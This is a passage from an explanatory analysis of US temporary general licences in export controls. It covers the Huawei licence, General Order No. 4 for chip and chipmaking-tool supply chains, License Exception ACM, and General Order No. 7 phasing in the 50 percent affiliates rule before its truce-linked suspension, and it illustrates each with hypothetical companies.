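BIS also withdrew the permission for 5G standards work because it said the EAR already dealt with the matter adequately, since they exclude technology that anyone may obtain and pass on. That exclusion did not help engineers who needed to discuss unpublished technology at standards meetings that Huawei attended. Many companies asked for the permission back, arguing that the United States wanted its industry to influence international standards. In June 2020 BIS issued a separate rule letting them release less sensitive technology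 to standards bodies without a licence, even if Huawei was a member.

### Chips for Huawei's new products

The temporary general licence for Huawei was not a general permission to sell chips to the company. Some chips still reached Huawei lawfully by other routes, and three shipments in early 2020 show the difference between those routes and the licence.

Under Huawei's temporary general licence, for example, a US company could send Huawei a replacement chip for a base station that a carrier already operated, if the carrier's contract with Huawei dated from before the cut-off and the chip had needed no licence before the listing.

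The company then sends an identical chip for a phone that Huawei is about to launch. The TGL does not apply because making a new phone does not count as servicing an existing one, so the company needs an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in its February 2020 renewal that it would review such applications under a presumption of denial. Any licence it did grant was separate from the TGL and unaffected by the TGL's end date.

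A factory in Asia makes the third chip with American machines, but the chip contains very little American content. When BIS issued the first TGL, JD Supra explained that the listing applied to foreign goods only if they had more than a minimal share of US content. An older rule, however, also covered some sensitive products made directly from US technology. A chip outside both rules needed no US permission, so Huawei could buy it for a new phone whether or not the TGL was in force.

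BIS closed much of this last route in 2020. From 15 May it required a licence for certain chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using US technology or equipment. In August it extended the requirement to chips that Huawei had not designed. The rule then covered items made with controlled US technology for Huawei or a Huawei device, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*.

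The first step took effect on the day the last extension of the TGL began. BIS was restricting Huawei's supply of new chips while still letting carriers maintain old equipment, so the extension was not simply another concession to the company.

### The dispute over renewal

By March 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce was looking for a way to end the repeated extensions, and it presented its call for comments as part of an effort to find "a permanent solution". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Comments on Future Extensions of Temporary General License (TGL)* (2020) asked companies how long they would need to replace Huawei equipment, what this would cost and whether there were uses for which no substitute existed.

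The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 25 comments on the Huawei temporary general licence (TGL), which *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarises and answers. All thirteen comments from companies and major trade associations supported the TGL. The other twelve, from private individuals or anonymous writers, were highly critical and called for BIS to end it immediately.

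Rural carriers had the most immediate problem. According to commenters such as the Rural Wireless Association, as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment. The Federal Communications Commission had already barred carriers in November 2019 from spending its Universal Service Fund subsidies on Huawei or ZTE equipment, and in February 2020 Congress passed a law authorising $1 billion to help rural carriers replace it. But replacement would take time, and carriers warned of gaps in service if they had to hurry. The pandemic was also straining their networks and finances.

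Companies also argued that cutting Huawei out of work on security flaws would leave American users less safe. Millions of people owned Huawei devices, and a device becomes easier to attack when it stops receiving updates. Phone makers, software developers and network operators have to work together to find flaws and to write and test patches.

The critics replied, in effect, that the government had listed Huawei as a threat to national security and so should not keep authorising trade with it. Some of the companies' requests strengthened this objection. Many companies wanted BIS to make the licence permanent or extend it by three to eighteen months at a time, and some wanted it to cover equipment newer than May 2019. Carriers asked to replace older systems only as they wore out in the ordinary course of business, which might have prolonged the transition for many years.

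BIS rejected parts of both arguments. It denied that the TGL had undermined national security, saying it had limited the permitted transactions from the start. But it refused to move the cut-off date, because covering newer equipment would have weakened the incentive to find other suppliers. It agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions burdened industry and government but, unlike most of them, decided to let the licence end.

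Neither side had good evidence of how much the licence was helping Huawei. BIS could have asked exporters for their certifications and logs. It referred to its "knowledge of" the TGL's use, but gave no figures for the trade involved when it explained its decision.

### What survived after August 2020

When the Commerce Department announced the last extension in May, it warned companies that it might end the permitted activities after 13 August and that they should be ready to apply for individual licences. The TGL expired on that date, according to International Trade Insights' *U.S. Adds 38 New Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2020). A rule effective on 17 August deleted the TGL's text and added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, many of them in the company's cloud computing business, which brought the total to 152.

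In the same rule, BIS made one of the TGL's permissions permanent by adding a footnote to the Entity List that allowed companies to tell Huawei about security flaws on much the same terms as before. The footnote took effect four days after the TGL's last day, so the permission lapsed for the three days in between.

The footnote addressed only some of the companies' security concerns, although BIS presented it as a response to them. A researcher could still report a flaw to Huawei, but the separate permissions to supply software fixes for existing networks and consumer devices had ended. A US company might therefore need an individual licence to supply code that Huawei needed for a patch. BIS kept the presumption of denial for most exports to Huawei and promised case-by-case review only for certain foreign-made items that could support mobile technology no more advanced than 4G.

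BIS let the licence expire even though all thirteen business commenters had asked for it to be renewed. This disproved the strongest version of the critics' fear, that BIS would keep renewing the licence for as long as companies asked. Rural carriers had not finished replacing their equipment when it expired, which suggests that BIS did not base the end date on how long the transition needed.

Within four days of the TGL's expiry, BIS tightened its rule on foreign-made chips, and that rule restricted Huawei's supplies for new products. The TGL had never covered those supplies, so Huawei's later difficulties are poor evidence of how much the TGL had helped it.

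## How did the chip supply-chain licences of 2022 to 2025 work?

General Order No. 4 let companies keep using workshops and test plants in China after BIS restricted the chips and tools that those plants worked on. Unlike the ZTE and Huawei licences, the order named no company, so any firm could use it if the work was of a permitted kind and no Chinese company was involved in a way the order prohibited.

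The first version of the order, from October 2022, covered AI chips and lapsed after six months. In October 2023 BIS replaced it with two temporary general licences, one for parts of chipmaking tools and one for AI chips, and it widened both in December 2024. The whole order ceased to be part of the regulations on 1 January 2026, although some of its end dates were still a year away.

### The first version: AI chips in transit

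On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for AI chips going to China. The requirement also covered chips that were only passing through China on their way to customers elsewhere.

BIS issued the first TGL in the same rule. It was meant "to avoid disruption of supply chains" for items intended for customers outside China, according to *New BIS License Types C65* (2023), a notice to companies that declare exports in the government's Automated Export System. The TGL authorised shipments to and within China for integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. BIS amended the TGL in January 2023, when it extended the chip controls to Macau.

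The TGL covered ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, the related software and technology, and any computer or chip listed under other ECCNs that performed at least as well. Companies could not use the licence if they were headquartered in a D:1 or D:5 country or in Group E, which contains countries that the United States embargoes or regards as supporters of terrorism. Neither the end user nor the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) could be in China or Macau.

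The chip TGL, which BIS described as protection for supply chains, let companies "continue or engage in" the permitted work, so its terms did not limit it to existing supply chains. Even a firm that had never tested a chip in China could use it. The earlier Huawei licence, by contrast, covered network maintenance only under contracts signed before the cut-off date.

The Automated Export System had no code for the TGL until March 2023, about three weeks before the licence expired. Without that code, C65, officials had no simple way to count shipments under the licence from export declarations. The new code would still have missed much of the trade, because companies file these declarations for exports from the United States, not for chips shipped from Taiwan to China.

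#### Letters for everyone else

The October 2022 rule also restricted supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China. This affected American and allied toolmakers that bought parts from Chinese workshops, and the TGL gave them no relief. Instead, a senior BIS official issued "supply chain authorisation letters" to individual companies that faced an actual or possible disruption. Each letter had its own terms, and only the recipient and the parties authorised in it could rely on it.

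A year later, BIS conceded in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the first TGL "was not broad enough in scope" to deal with the unintended consequences of its rule. It described the letters, which lasted a year, as a short-term bridge.

BIS let the TGL expire on 7 April 2023. It said the licence had helped in the first months, but that only a small number of companies making AI chips and related items had used it, and that they had obtained other permissions before it expired. One commenter credited "the TGL" with preventing major disruption and asked for at least another year to move work out of China. BIS interpreted this as praise for the letters rather than the TGL.

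If BIS was right, the lapse did little damage. However, it made the arrangements harder for outsiders to follow, because the TGL was public and BIS does not normally publish individual licences and letters.

### Two licences in October 2023

BIS published two rules on 25 October 2023, one on chipmaking equipment and one on AI chips, and each added a TGL to General Order No. 4. Both TGLs took effect on 17 November.

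In the equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it did not intend to bring back the expired TGL for chips. The chip rule nevertheless contained a new TGL for much the same work. The most likely explanation is that the chip rule extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from those also in A:5 or A:6. Companies that assembled or tested AI chips in Vietnam, for example, faced the problem that companies in China had faced a year earlier.

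The two TGLs differed most in whose nationality mattered. For tool parts, BIS considered the nationality of the company that ordered the work, so the workshop could be Chinese. For AI chips, it considered the plant that did the work, and Chinese-owned plants did not qualify. The table lists the main terms. For the chip TGL, it follows BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* as it stood in February 2025 but omits the items added in December 2024.

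| | Parts TGL | Chip TGL |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement lifted | § 744.23(a)(4), on supplies for making chipmaking equipment in Macau or a D:5 country | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), on AI chips and related items |
| Items a company could send | Items on the Commerce Control List under anti-terrorism controls only, such as 3B991 and 3B992 | 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z, 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z, 5A002.z, 5A004.z, 5A992.z, 5D002.z, 5D992.z, and related software and technology |
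| Company that had to qualify | The one directing the work: headquarters in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, and no majority owner from Macau or a D:5 country | The plant doing the work: neither its own headquarters nor its ultimate parent's in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Permitted work | Developing or producing parts, components or equipment | Integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution |
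| Final user | No separate condition | Outside the restricted country groups, and not a Macau or D:5 company |
| End date set in 2023 | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |

The entries ending in ".z" cover products that the Commerce Control List already controlled for another reason, such as encryption, but that also contain AI chips or perform like them. In 2022 exporters had to work out for themselves which products these were. The 2023 chip rule listed nine entries.

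#### Parts for chipmaking tools

Section 744.23(a)(4) is an end-use control, which applies because of what the recipient will do with the goods. As BIS explained it, a supplier needed a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to a company headquartered and located in Macau or a D:5 country if the company would use the item to develop or produce front-end chipmaking equipment or certain parts for it. Front-end equipment builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, before the chips are cut apart and packaged. BIS wanted to hold back China's chipmaking equipment industry, which could in time make the US controls on advanced chip production obsolete.

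The control also affected allied toolmakers with Chinese suppliers. BIS partly solved this problem by permanently narrowing the control. From November 2023, it applied only to goods on the Commerce Control List and only to front-end equipment, and BIS excluded certain masks and reticles, the patterned plates that chipmakers use to print circuits. The control also did not cover replacement parts for already completed tools.

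The parts TGL temporarily covered what remained. BIS wanted to give toolmakers "additional time to identify alternative sources of supply" in countries not under a US arms embargo, or to get individual licences if they kept their existing suppliers.

The TGL covered manufacturing inputs only if they were under anti-terrorism controls alone, the lightest treatment on the Commerce Control List. The goods made from them could be more sensitive, including parts for tools in ECCN 3B001, which contains some of the chipmaking equipment that BIS restricts most tightly.

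Brandsma, a fictional Dutch company, makes etching tools. A Chinese-owned workshop in Wuxi builds the gas panels for them, using American-made valves classified under ECCN 3B991. Brandsma installs the panels in Eindhoven and sells the tools to a chipmaker in Ireland. No party is on a restricted-party list.

Brandsma knows that the workshop will use the valves to produce a component of front-end equipment, so § 744.23(a)(4) requires a licence to send them to Wuxi. The parts TGL lifts that requirement because the valves are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons and the workshop is following the instructions of a Dutch company with no Chinese majority owner, so Brandsma can send them without applying. Both Brandsma and the workshop have to keep a record of Brandsma's instructions.

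If a toolmaker headquartered in Shanghai ordered the same panel from the same workshop, the valve supplier would need an individual licence. The valves and panel would be identical, but the order excluded production directed by a company headquartered in China, which it called "indigenous" production.

The result did not depend on the customer being Irish, because the parts TGL had no condition about where the finished tools would go. Brandsma could also have used it for panels in tools bound for a Chinese factory that made older kinds of chips, though the sale of the tool would have had to comply with any controls on the tool itself. If Brandsma had known from the start that the tool was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, it could not have used the TGL for the valves either, because the order did not cover goods with another known prohibited end use.

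Few companies seem to have needed the parts TGL. BIS estimated that 11 would have to keep records under it. In the same passage, BIS gave 1 August 2024 as the date the record-keeping provision would end, which conflicts with the licence's own end date of 31 December 2025. The licence's date is the one with legal force, and the earlier one may be left over from a draft.

#### AI chips

The chip TGL had two main conditions, one on the plant's owner and one on the final user, but BIS drafted them badly. It introduced them with "either of the following", which implied that one was enough, and then joined them with "and", which implied that both were required. If one had been enough, a German-owned plant in China could have tested AI chips for a buyer in Shanghai. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to allow that, because the licence was for supply chains serving customers elsewhere. A careful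 exporter would have made sure that it met both conditions.

Calder Devices, the invented chip designer from Oregon, met both conditions when it sent chips to a German company's plant in Suzhou for a customer in Munich. Suppose the German owner then sells the plant to a company headquartered in Shanghai. The staff, machines, chips and customer stay the same, but the plant's ultimate parent is now in a D:5 country, so Calder cannot use the chip TGL for its next batch. Calder therefore has to keep checking who owns its contractor for as long as it uses the plant.

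The same sale would not have caused a problem for Brandsma if the plant had been making gas panels, because the parts TGL did not depend on who owned the plant.

### More items and later dates: December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which it classified as ECCN 3A090.c. It added items from both groups to General Order No. 4 at the same time, so companies had relief from the day the new restrictions began.

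The additions to the parts TGL were certain equipment in ECCNs 3B001 and 3B993, plus 3B994 and the associated software and technology. *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), another notice for users of the Automated Export System, lists them by sub-paragraph. The TGL still lifted only the restriction in § 744.23(a)(4).

BIS gave two permissions for high-bandwidth memory. A company could send the memory to a qualifying plant in China on the same terms as an AI chip. It could also have the memory built into a larger product, and the memory could then be used in any country if that product was not itself on the chip TGL's list. For example, a company from outside China could have controlled memory built into a network router and sell the router to a Chinese customer, provided that no other rule restricted the router. The second permission was the only part of the chip TGL that allowed a controlled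 item to end up with a user in China, and it did not cover production directed by a Chinese company.

BIS amended the order again on 16 January 2025, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). That rule mainly concerned the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on their customers, but it also corrected and clarified the December changes. By February, the order had different end dates for different items.

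| Items | End date set in October 2023 | End date in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the original parts TGL | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2026 |
| Chipmaking equipment added in December 2024 | Not yet covered | 31 December 2026 |
| AI chips and the computers containing them | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Not yet covered | 31 December 2026 |

Toolmakers therefore had an extra year, at least on paper. Companies that sent AI chips to China for testing did not.

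### How the order ended

The extra year was no longer in the regulations by May 2026. Paragraph (d) of BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, which had contained all of General Order No. 4, contained only the word "Reserved" in that month's text. It was still empty on 28 November.

The cause appears to be an instruction from 2023. When BIS created the parts TGL, it included in its equipment rule an amendment that would delete paragraph (d) and reserve the space on 1 January 2026. The chip rule likewise limited its own amendment to the order to just over two years, ending on the same date. These arrangements made sense in 2023, when both TGLs were due to expire on 31 December 2025. But the deletion covered the entire paragraph, including anything BIS might add to it later.

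BIS then moved several end dates to December 2026 but seems to have left the old instruction in place. The list of amendments printed under the orders supports this explanation. By May 2026, the list included a reference to the Federal Register page with the 2023 deletion, which was absent in February 2025, but it included no rule from 2026. Nothing in the list suggests that BIS made a new decision to end the parts TGL early.

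An outdated cross-reference also suggests that the deletion was an accident. General Order No. 6, the open-ended licence for gate-all-around transistor technology, bars certain work on items "identified under paragraph (d)(2)(i)", which was the chip TGL's list. In November 2026 the cross-reference was still in the regulations, although the list was gone. Officials who had planned the deletion would probably have corrected it.

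Someone at BIS may have noticed the old instruction and chosen to let it take effect. The deletion made no difference for AI chips, because that permission was due to end on 31 December 2025 anyway and BIS did not extend it. For tool parts and high-bandwidth memory, the deletion removed a year of relief that BIS had published. A company that kept shipping in 2026 could argue that the later end date overrode the earlier instruction, but it would be relying on a licence that was no longer in the current regulations.

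The licence requirement for AI chips remained in force after the order ended. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed this for buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

### Advanced Compute Manufacturing: a permanent exception, but not for China

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which has no expiry date, now covers much of what the chip TGL covered outside China. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, almost a year before the chip TGL ended.

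BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, like the chip TGL, lets controlled chips pass through a foreign plant on their way to a permitted customer. Under the February 2025 text, a company may send eligible items abroad for development, production or storage if the final customers are outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The EAR defines "production" to include assembly and testing. The item list is close to the chip TGL's and includes high-bandwidth memory.

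Four conditions decide whether a company can use it:

- **Location.** The plant cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country. A plant elsewhere is also ruled out if the ultimate consignee, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of those places.
- **Ownership.** The plant must belong to the private sector. A company that a foreign government wholly owns or otherwise controls does not qualify.
- **Design.** Chips in the higher performance tier, 3A090.a, qualify only if an "approved" or "authorized" designer created them. The tier below, 3A090.b, has no such condition.
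- **Accounting.** The exporter must be able to say how many controlled items went into each plant and how many came out, and must update those records at least every six months.

The design condition ties ACM to the customer checks that BIS introduced in the same week. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS set up lists of approved chip designers and of approved assembly and test companies, and firms can apply to join them.

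The accounting duty is more useful for detecting diversion than the instructions and lists of recipients that companies kept under General Order No. 4. Those records would show who had ordered the work, but not whether a plant had received 5,000 chips and shipped only 4,800.

ACM differs from the chip TGL mainly in its location condition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described ACM as open to all countries except those under an arms embargo. China is under such an embargo. During 2025 a company could therefore use either ACM or the chip TGL for a plant in Vietnam, but only the TGL for a plant in China. When the TGL ended, ACM did not replace it for plants in China.

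#### How the exception survived

The status of licence exception ACM was uncertain for its first two years. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not say which of the rule's useful parts it would keep. Morrison Foerster wrote that it had been unclear ever since whether some elements were still valid. BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, deleting several licence exceptions but keeping ACM.

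Keeping ACM mattered because the November rule also restored the licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended them to five more countries. Two of the five, Malaysia and Singapore, have large chip assembly and test industries. Without an exception, many companies that used plants there would have had to apply for individual licences, even for chips bound for customers in Europe.

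If Calder moved its work from Suzhou to a privately owned German plant in Penang, Malaysia, it could use ACM under the February 2025 wording, provided that it counted the chips entering and leaving the plant. Its chips are in the lower tier, so the design condition does not apply, and its customer is still in Munich. If Calder sent the same chips back to Suzhou, ACM would not apply, however good its records were.

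### What was left for work in China

Some testing in China can probably continue under License Exception TMP, which covers temporary exports. In October 2023 BIS made TMP available to eligible companies that send foreign-made AI chips to China for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. BIS called its failure to do so in 2022 an "inadvertent oversight". It placed the permission in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii), and Crowell & Moring was still referring exporters to the exceptions in that provision in June 2026. TMP does not cover mounting chips on boards or distributing them from China, which the chip TGL had allowed.

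Nothing comparable replaced the parts TGL. ACM covers chips, computers and their software and technology, but not chipmaking equipment, and none of the General Orders in force in November 2026 covers what the parts TGL did. Toolmakers still benefit from the permanent changes BIS made in 2023, including the limit to front-end equipment, but they need individual licences for transactions that § 744.23(a)(4) still covers.

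Those licences may be hard to get. Under the review policy it set in October 2023, BIS would presume denial of an application to supply a Chinese-owned workshop, unless a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction could do the same job, in which case it would presume approval. Brandsma could therefore hope for a licence to send its American valves to Wuxi mainly if it could have bought equivalent valves elsewhere. It could also have the panels made at a plant of its own in China, because BIS described § 744.23(a)(4) as applying to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If neither option worked, it would need a supplier outside China, which BIS had meant toolmakers to look for while the parts TGL lasted.

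## How was a temporary licence used to phase in the 50 percent ownership rule?

Under the chip TGL, a plant's owner determined whether exporters could send chips there. In September 2025, BIS also tied Entity List restrictions to ownership. Its affiliates rule extended them to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. General Order No. 7, the TGL that BIS published with the rule, delayed the rule's effect for some of those companies until 1 December 2025. The US government suspended the whole rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

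### From separate companies to shared ownership

Until then, BIS had not extended the restrictions on a listed company to businesses that were "legally distinct" from it. The restrictions covered a branch in the same country, even if it traded under another name, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary. Exporters could supply such a subsidiary freely unless BIS had listed it too or they knew that the goods were meant for the listed owner.

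In the affiliates rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for abandoning this test. A listed company could set up a new foreign company and buy through it. BIS then had to find the new company and publish another rule to list it, by which time the listed company might have created yet another.

BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long applied it to companies owned by people and firms under financial sanctions. Stakes counted whether listed parties held them directly or through other companies, and BIS added the stakes of different listed parties together. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List and by certain parties under Treasury sanctions. It did not cover US companies, whoever owned them.

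An affiliate could ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption. If listed parties held a significant stake of less than 50 percent, the exporter did not automatically need a licence but had to look more closely at where the goods might go.

### Why the rule reached chip supply chains

The rule also reached companies outside China, such as the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in 2024. The law firm Wikborg Rein explained that the affiliates rule was set to place Nexperia under the same export restrictions as its owner. On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take temporary control of the company.

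The dispute soon affected Nexperia's customers. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, China allowed Nexperia's chips to be exported from its territory again, but carmakers had to apply for waivers case by case, according to Tom's Hardware.

The rule also changed which goods needed a licence. Some Entity List entries have a footnote that extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. BIS extended the requirement in this way for Huawei in 2020. Under the affiliates rule, the footnote applied to an affiliate even if the owner with the footnote held only a small part of the qualifying stake. In one of BIS's examples, two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of another company, which is subject to both owners' footnotes. A chip factory in Asia could therefore need a US licence to supply a customer because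 a listed company with a 15 percent stake in that customer had the footnote.

### The two permissions in General Order No. 7

General Order No. 7 gave two separate permissions, and a shipment needed to fit only one of them.

The first permission covered goods going to or within a country in group A:5 or A:6, regardless of who the affiliate's other shareholders were. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) names Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Israel among these countries. The order's wording concerns the destination of the goods, so an affiliate in Germany could not use the permission to order equipment for delivery to Vietnam. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) instead described the permission as covering an affiliate "located in" a cooperating country.

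The second permission covered joint ventures between listed companies and a partner headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country. The partner could not be on a list, and listed companies could not own half or more of the partner. Goods could go to such a joint venture anywhere except countries in groups E:1 and E:2, the terrorism-supporting and embargoed countries. China is in neither group, so a joint venture in Shanghai between a listed Chinese company and an American one could qualify.

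BIS did not define "joint venture" in the order or set a minimum stake for the allied partner, so a 10 percent stake held by a Japanese company might have satisfied the wording. An exporter relying on so small a stake would have taken a risk, because BIS could have argued that a minor investor does not turn a subsidiary into a joint venture.

Unlike General Order No. 4, the order had no list of eligible goods. It lifted only the Entity List and Military End-User List requirements that applied to an affiliate because of its owners. It did not apply if a listed owner was a party to the sale, or if the affiliate's owners were under Treasury sanctions.

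BIS gave two end dates for the order in the same document. The section on dates lists 28 November, 60 days after the rule took effect, but the regulation itself lists 1 December, which was the binding date.

### The ownership arithmetic

Marlow Power, a hypothetical company, makes chips for electric motors. Two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 and 25 percent of it. Marlow is not on any list, and neither shareholder controls it alone. A Texas company wants to sell Marlow test equipment that is not on the Commerce Control List and would normally need no licence.

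The two stakes add up to 55 percent, so the affiliates rule applies. If the second stake were 15 percent, the total would be 45 percent and the rule would not automatically require a licence.

The seller must then compare the owners' entries on the list. Suppose exports to the 30 percent shareholder need a licence only for goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews applications case by case. For the 25 percent shareholder, everything subject to the EAR needs a licence, and BIS presumes denial. BIS applied the strictest terms of any listed owner to the whole company. The test equipment therefore needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse, although the larger shareholder could have bought the same equipment without one.

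The restrictions also pass down through each layer of ownership. If Marlow owns half of a packaging company, that company is restricted too, because Marlow counts as a restricted owner. BIS does not multiply the percentages, so the packaging company is restricted even though the two listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 27.5 percent (half of 55 percent).

Whether the TGL helps depends on where Marlow takes delivery and who owns the other 45 percent:

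- **Germany.** The TGL covers the sale because Germany is in A:5. The Texas company can ship without applying, despite the presumption of denial.
- **Vietnam, with an allied partner.** Vietnam is in neither A:5 nor A:6, so the first permission does not apply. If a Japanese company holds the other 45 percent and runs Marlow as a joint venture with the two Chinese companies, the second permission does.
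- **Vietnam, without one.** If Vietnamese investors hold the 45 percent, neither permission applies. The seller needed an individual licence from 29 September 2025, the day the rule took effect, until the government suspended the rule.

The TGL phased the rule in by destination and partner. The third version of Marlow had no transition apart from a savings clause, which let goods already on their way on 29 September arrive by 29 October. The other two versions had about nine weeks to find new suppliers, change their ownership or apply for licences.

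Under the same distinction, suppliers could have used the first permission to ship to Nexperia's Dutch sites, but not to its operations in China. Those shipments would have needed the second permission, which would not have applied because Wingtech was Nexperia's parent company, not a partner in a joint venture with an allied firm.

### How much the licence softened the rule

BIS expected the affiliates rule to bring 245 more licence applications a year and the TGL to prevent 10 in the first year. The TGL was to last only about two months, in which roughly 40 of the extra applications would have arrived if they were spread evenly over the year. On these estimates, the TGL would have prevented about a quarter of them. The estimates do not show how much trade those applications represented.

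It also does not count the sales that companies delayed because they did not know who owned their customers. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2025) told BIS that the rule's immediate start and the "narrow and short-lived" TGL had forced companies to suspend transactions while they tried to trace several layers of ownership in places without reliable data. The council asked BIS for a 365-day reliance period and an indicative list of affiliates.

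BIS had anticipated part of this problem. It acknowledged that the government's searchable list of restricted parties would no longer include every restricted company, and it pointed exporters to commercial screening services. It also argued that exporters should already have been doing this research to comply with Treasury sanctions. That argument is stronger for banks and multinationals than for a small supplier that had only checked its customers' names against a list.

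An exporter could violate the rule without knowing that a listed company owned its customer. If the exporter knew of a listed shareholder but could not determine the size of its stake, it had to resolve the question, obtain a licence or find a licence exception that applied.

For a delivery to Germany, the exact share of the buyer that listed companies owned should not have mattered while the TGL was in force. If they owned less than half, the rule required no licence, and if they owned more, the TGL covered the sale. But BIS did not mention the TGL in its instructions for unresolved cases, so a cautious exporter might still have waited. For most deliveries to Vietnam or China, the exporter had to find out what share listed companies held and whether the remaining owners included a qualifying partner.

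### The stay and the truce with China

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China announced export controls on rare earths and related measures. The two governments then agreed that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and China would suspend the worldwide application of its October controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The White House published the terms on 1 November, after the Busan meeting.

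On 10 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended every change that the affiliates rule had made, including General Order No. 7. The rule and its TGL had been in force for six weeks, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The TGL's end date, 1 December, passed three weeks into the suspension, when nobody needed the licence.

The suspension covered the entire rule, not just its application to companies with listed Chinese owners. The law firm Paul, Weiss had understood this from the White House announcement, and BIS's notice confirmed it. The deal with China therefore also suspended the rule for subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, although Treasury sanctions could still restrict dealings with some of them.

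BIS did not mention China in the notice. It said it would keep evaluating the risks from affiliates during the year, and it scheduled the restrictions to return on 10 November 2026 with the same wording.

The restrictions did not return, because the truce continued. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the two governments would extend it from 10 November to 10 January 2027, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported. The extension gave them time to explore a larger economic deal. BIS filed its own extension on 5 November, five days before the restrictions were due to resume.

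China extended its side of the trade truce with the US on 9 November. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), it prolonged its export-control waivers for certain critical minerals until 10 January 2027 and continued to suspend measures against 11 US firms on its unreliable entities list and 16 on its export control list.

A separate Chinese suspension has a later end date. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that China would extend the suspension of its general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by two months, from 28 November to 27 January. Gallium and germanium are used in some specialised chips. China kept its ban on sales to US military users, so its suspension, like a TGL, left part of the restriction in force.

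The matching dates and official statements leave little doubt that diplomacy determined how long the affiliates rule would stay suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered no other explanation. In the extension, BIS gave no new assessment of the diversion risk and said it had not considered the public comments on the rule, leaving them for future rulemakings.

### The same sale under each tool

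While the stay suspends the rule, the Texas company does not have to do the work that the TGL had left to exporters, such as adding up the stakes of Marlow's shareholders or deciding whether a partnership counts as a joint venture. BIS estimated that the one-year stay would make all 245 applications unnecessary, compared with 10 under the TGL.

The stay also gave up more of the protection BIS had wanted. Under the TGL, a listed company could not set up a subsidiary in Vietnam and buy American goods through it without a licence. Under the stay it can, if the seller does not know the goods are meant for the listed owner and no other control applies. To prevent this, BIS has to identify the subsidiary and list it by name, which is the work the affiliates rule was supposed to reduce.

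The table shows the rules for Marlow's test equipment. The last column assumes that the affiliates rule returns without any new relief.

| Where Marlow takes delivery | 29 September to 9 November 2025 | During the stay | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | TGL, no application | No licence needed | Individual licence |
| Vietnam, joint venture with a Japanese company | TGL, no application | No licence needed | Individual licence |
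| Vietnam, no allied partner | Individual licence | No licence needed | Individual licence |

The stay matters less for advanced AI chips because other rules already cover them. Since 19 November 2026, a separate Bureau of Industry and Security rule has required chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The licence requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies also applies to those chips. The affiliates rule would have the most effect on ordinary equipment and components, which companies can often export without a licence unless the buyer is restricted.

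### No transition if the rule returns in January

If the stay lapses and BIS does nothing else, affiliates will have no transition period. General Order No. 7 would come back into force with the rest of the rule, but its end date is still 1 December 2025. The savings clause for goods in transit ended on 29 October 2025. BIS did not add a new TGL or savings clause when it extended the stay.

For joint ventures and customers in allied countries, the rule's return would therefore be more abrupt than its first introduction. The seller could keep supplying Marlow in Germany in September 2025, but in January 2027 it would have to stop and apply for a licence, and BIS would presume denial. But companies will have had more than a year to investigate their customers' owners, which they did not have the first time.

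Even the date the rule returns is slightly uncertain. BIS wrote in its summary that the suspension runs "through" 10 January, which would bring the rule back on the 11th, but its formal statement of dates uses "until" 10 January, which could mean the 10th. A careful exporter would complete its deliveries by the 9th.

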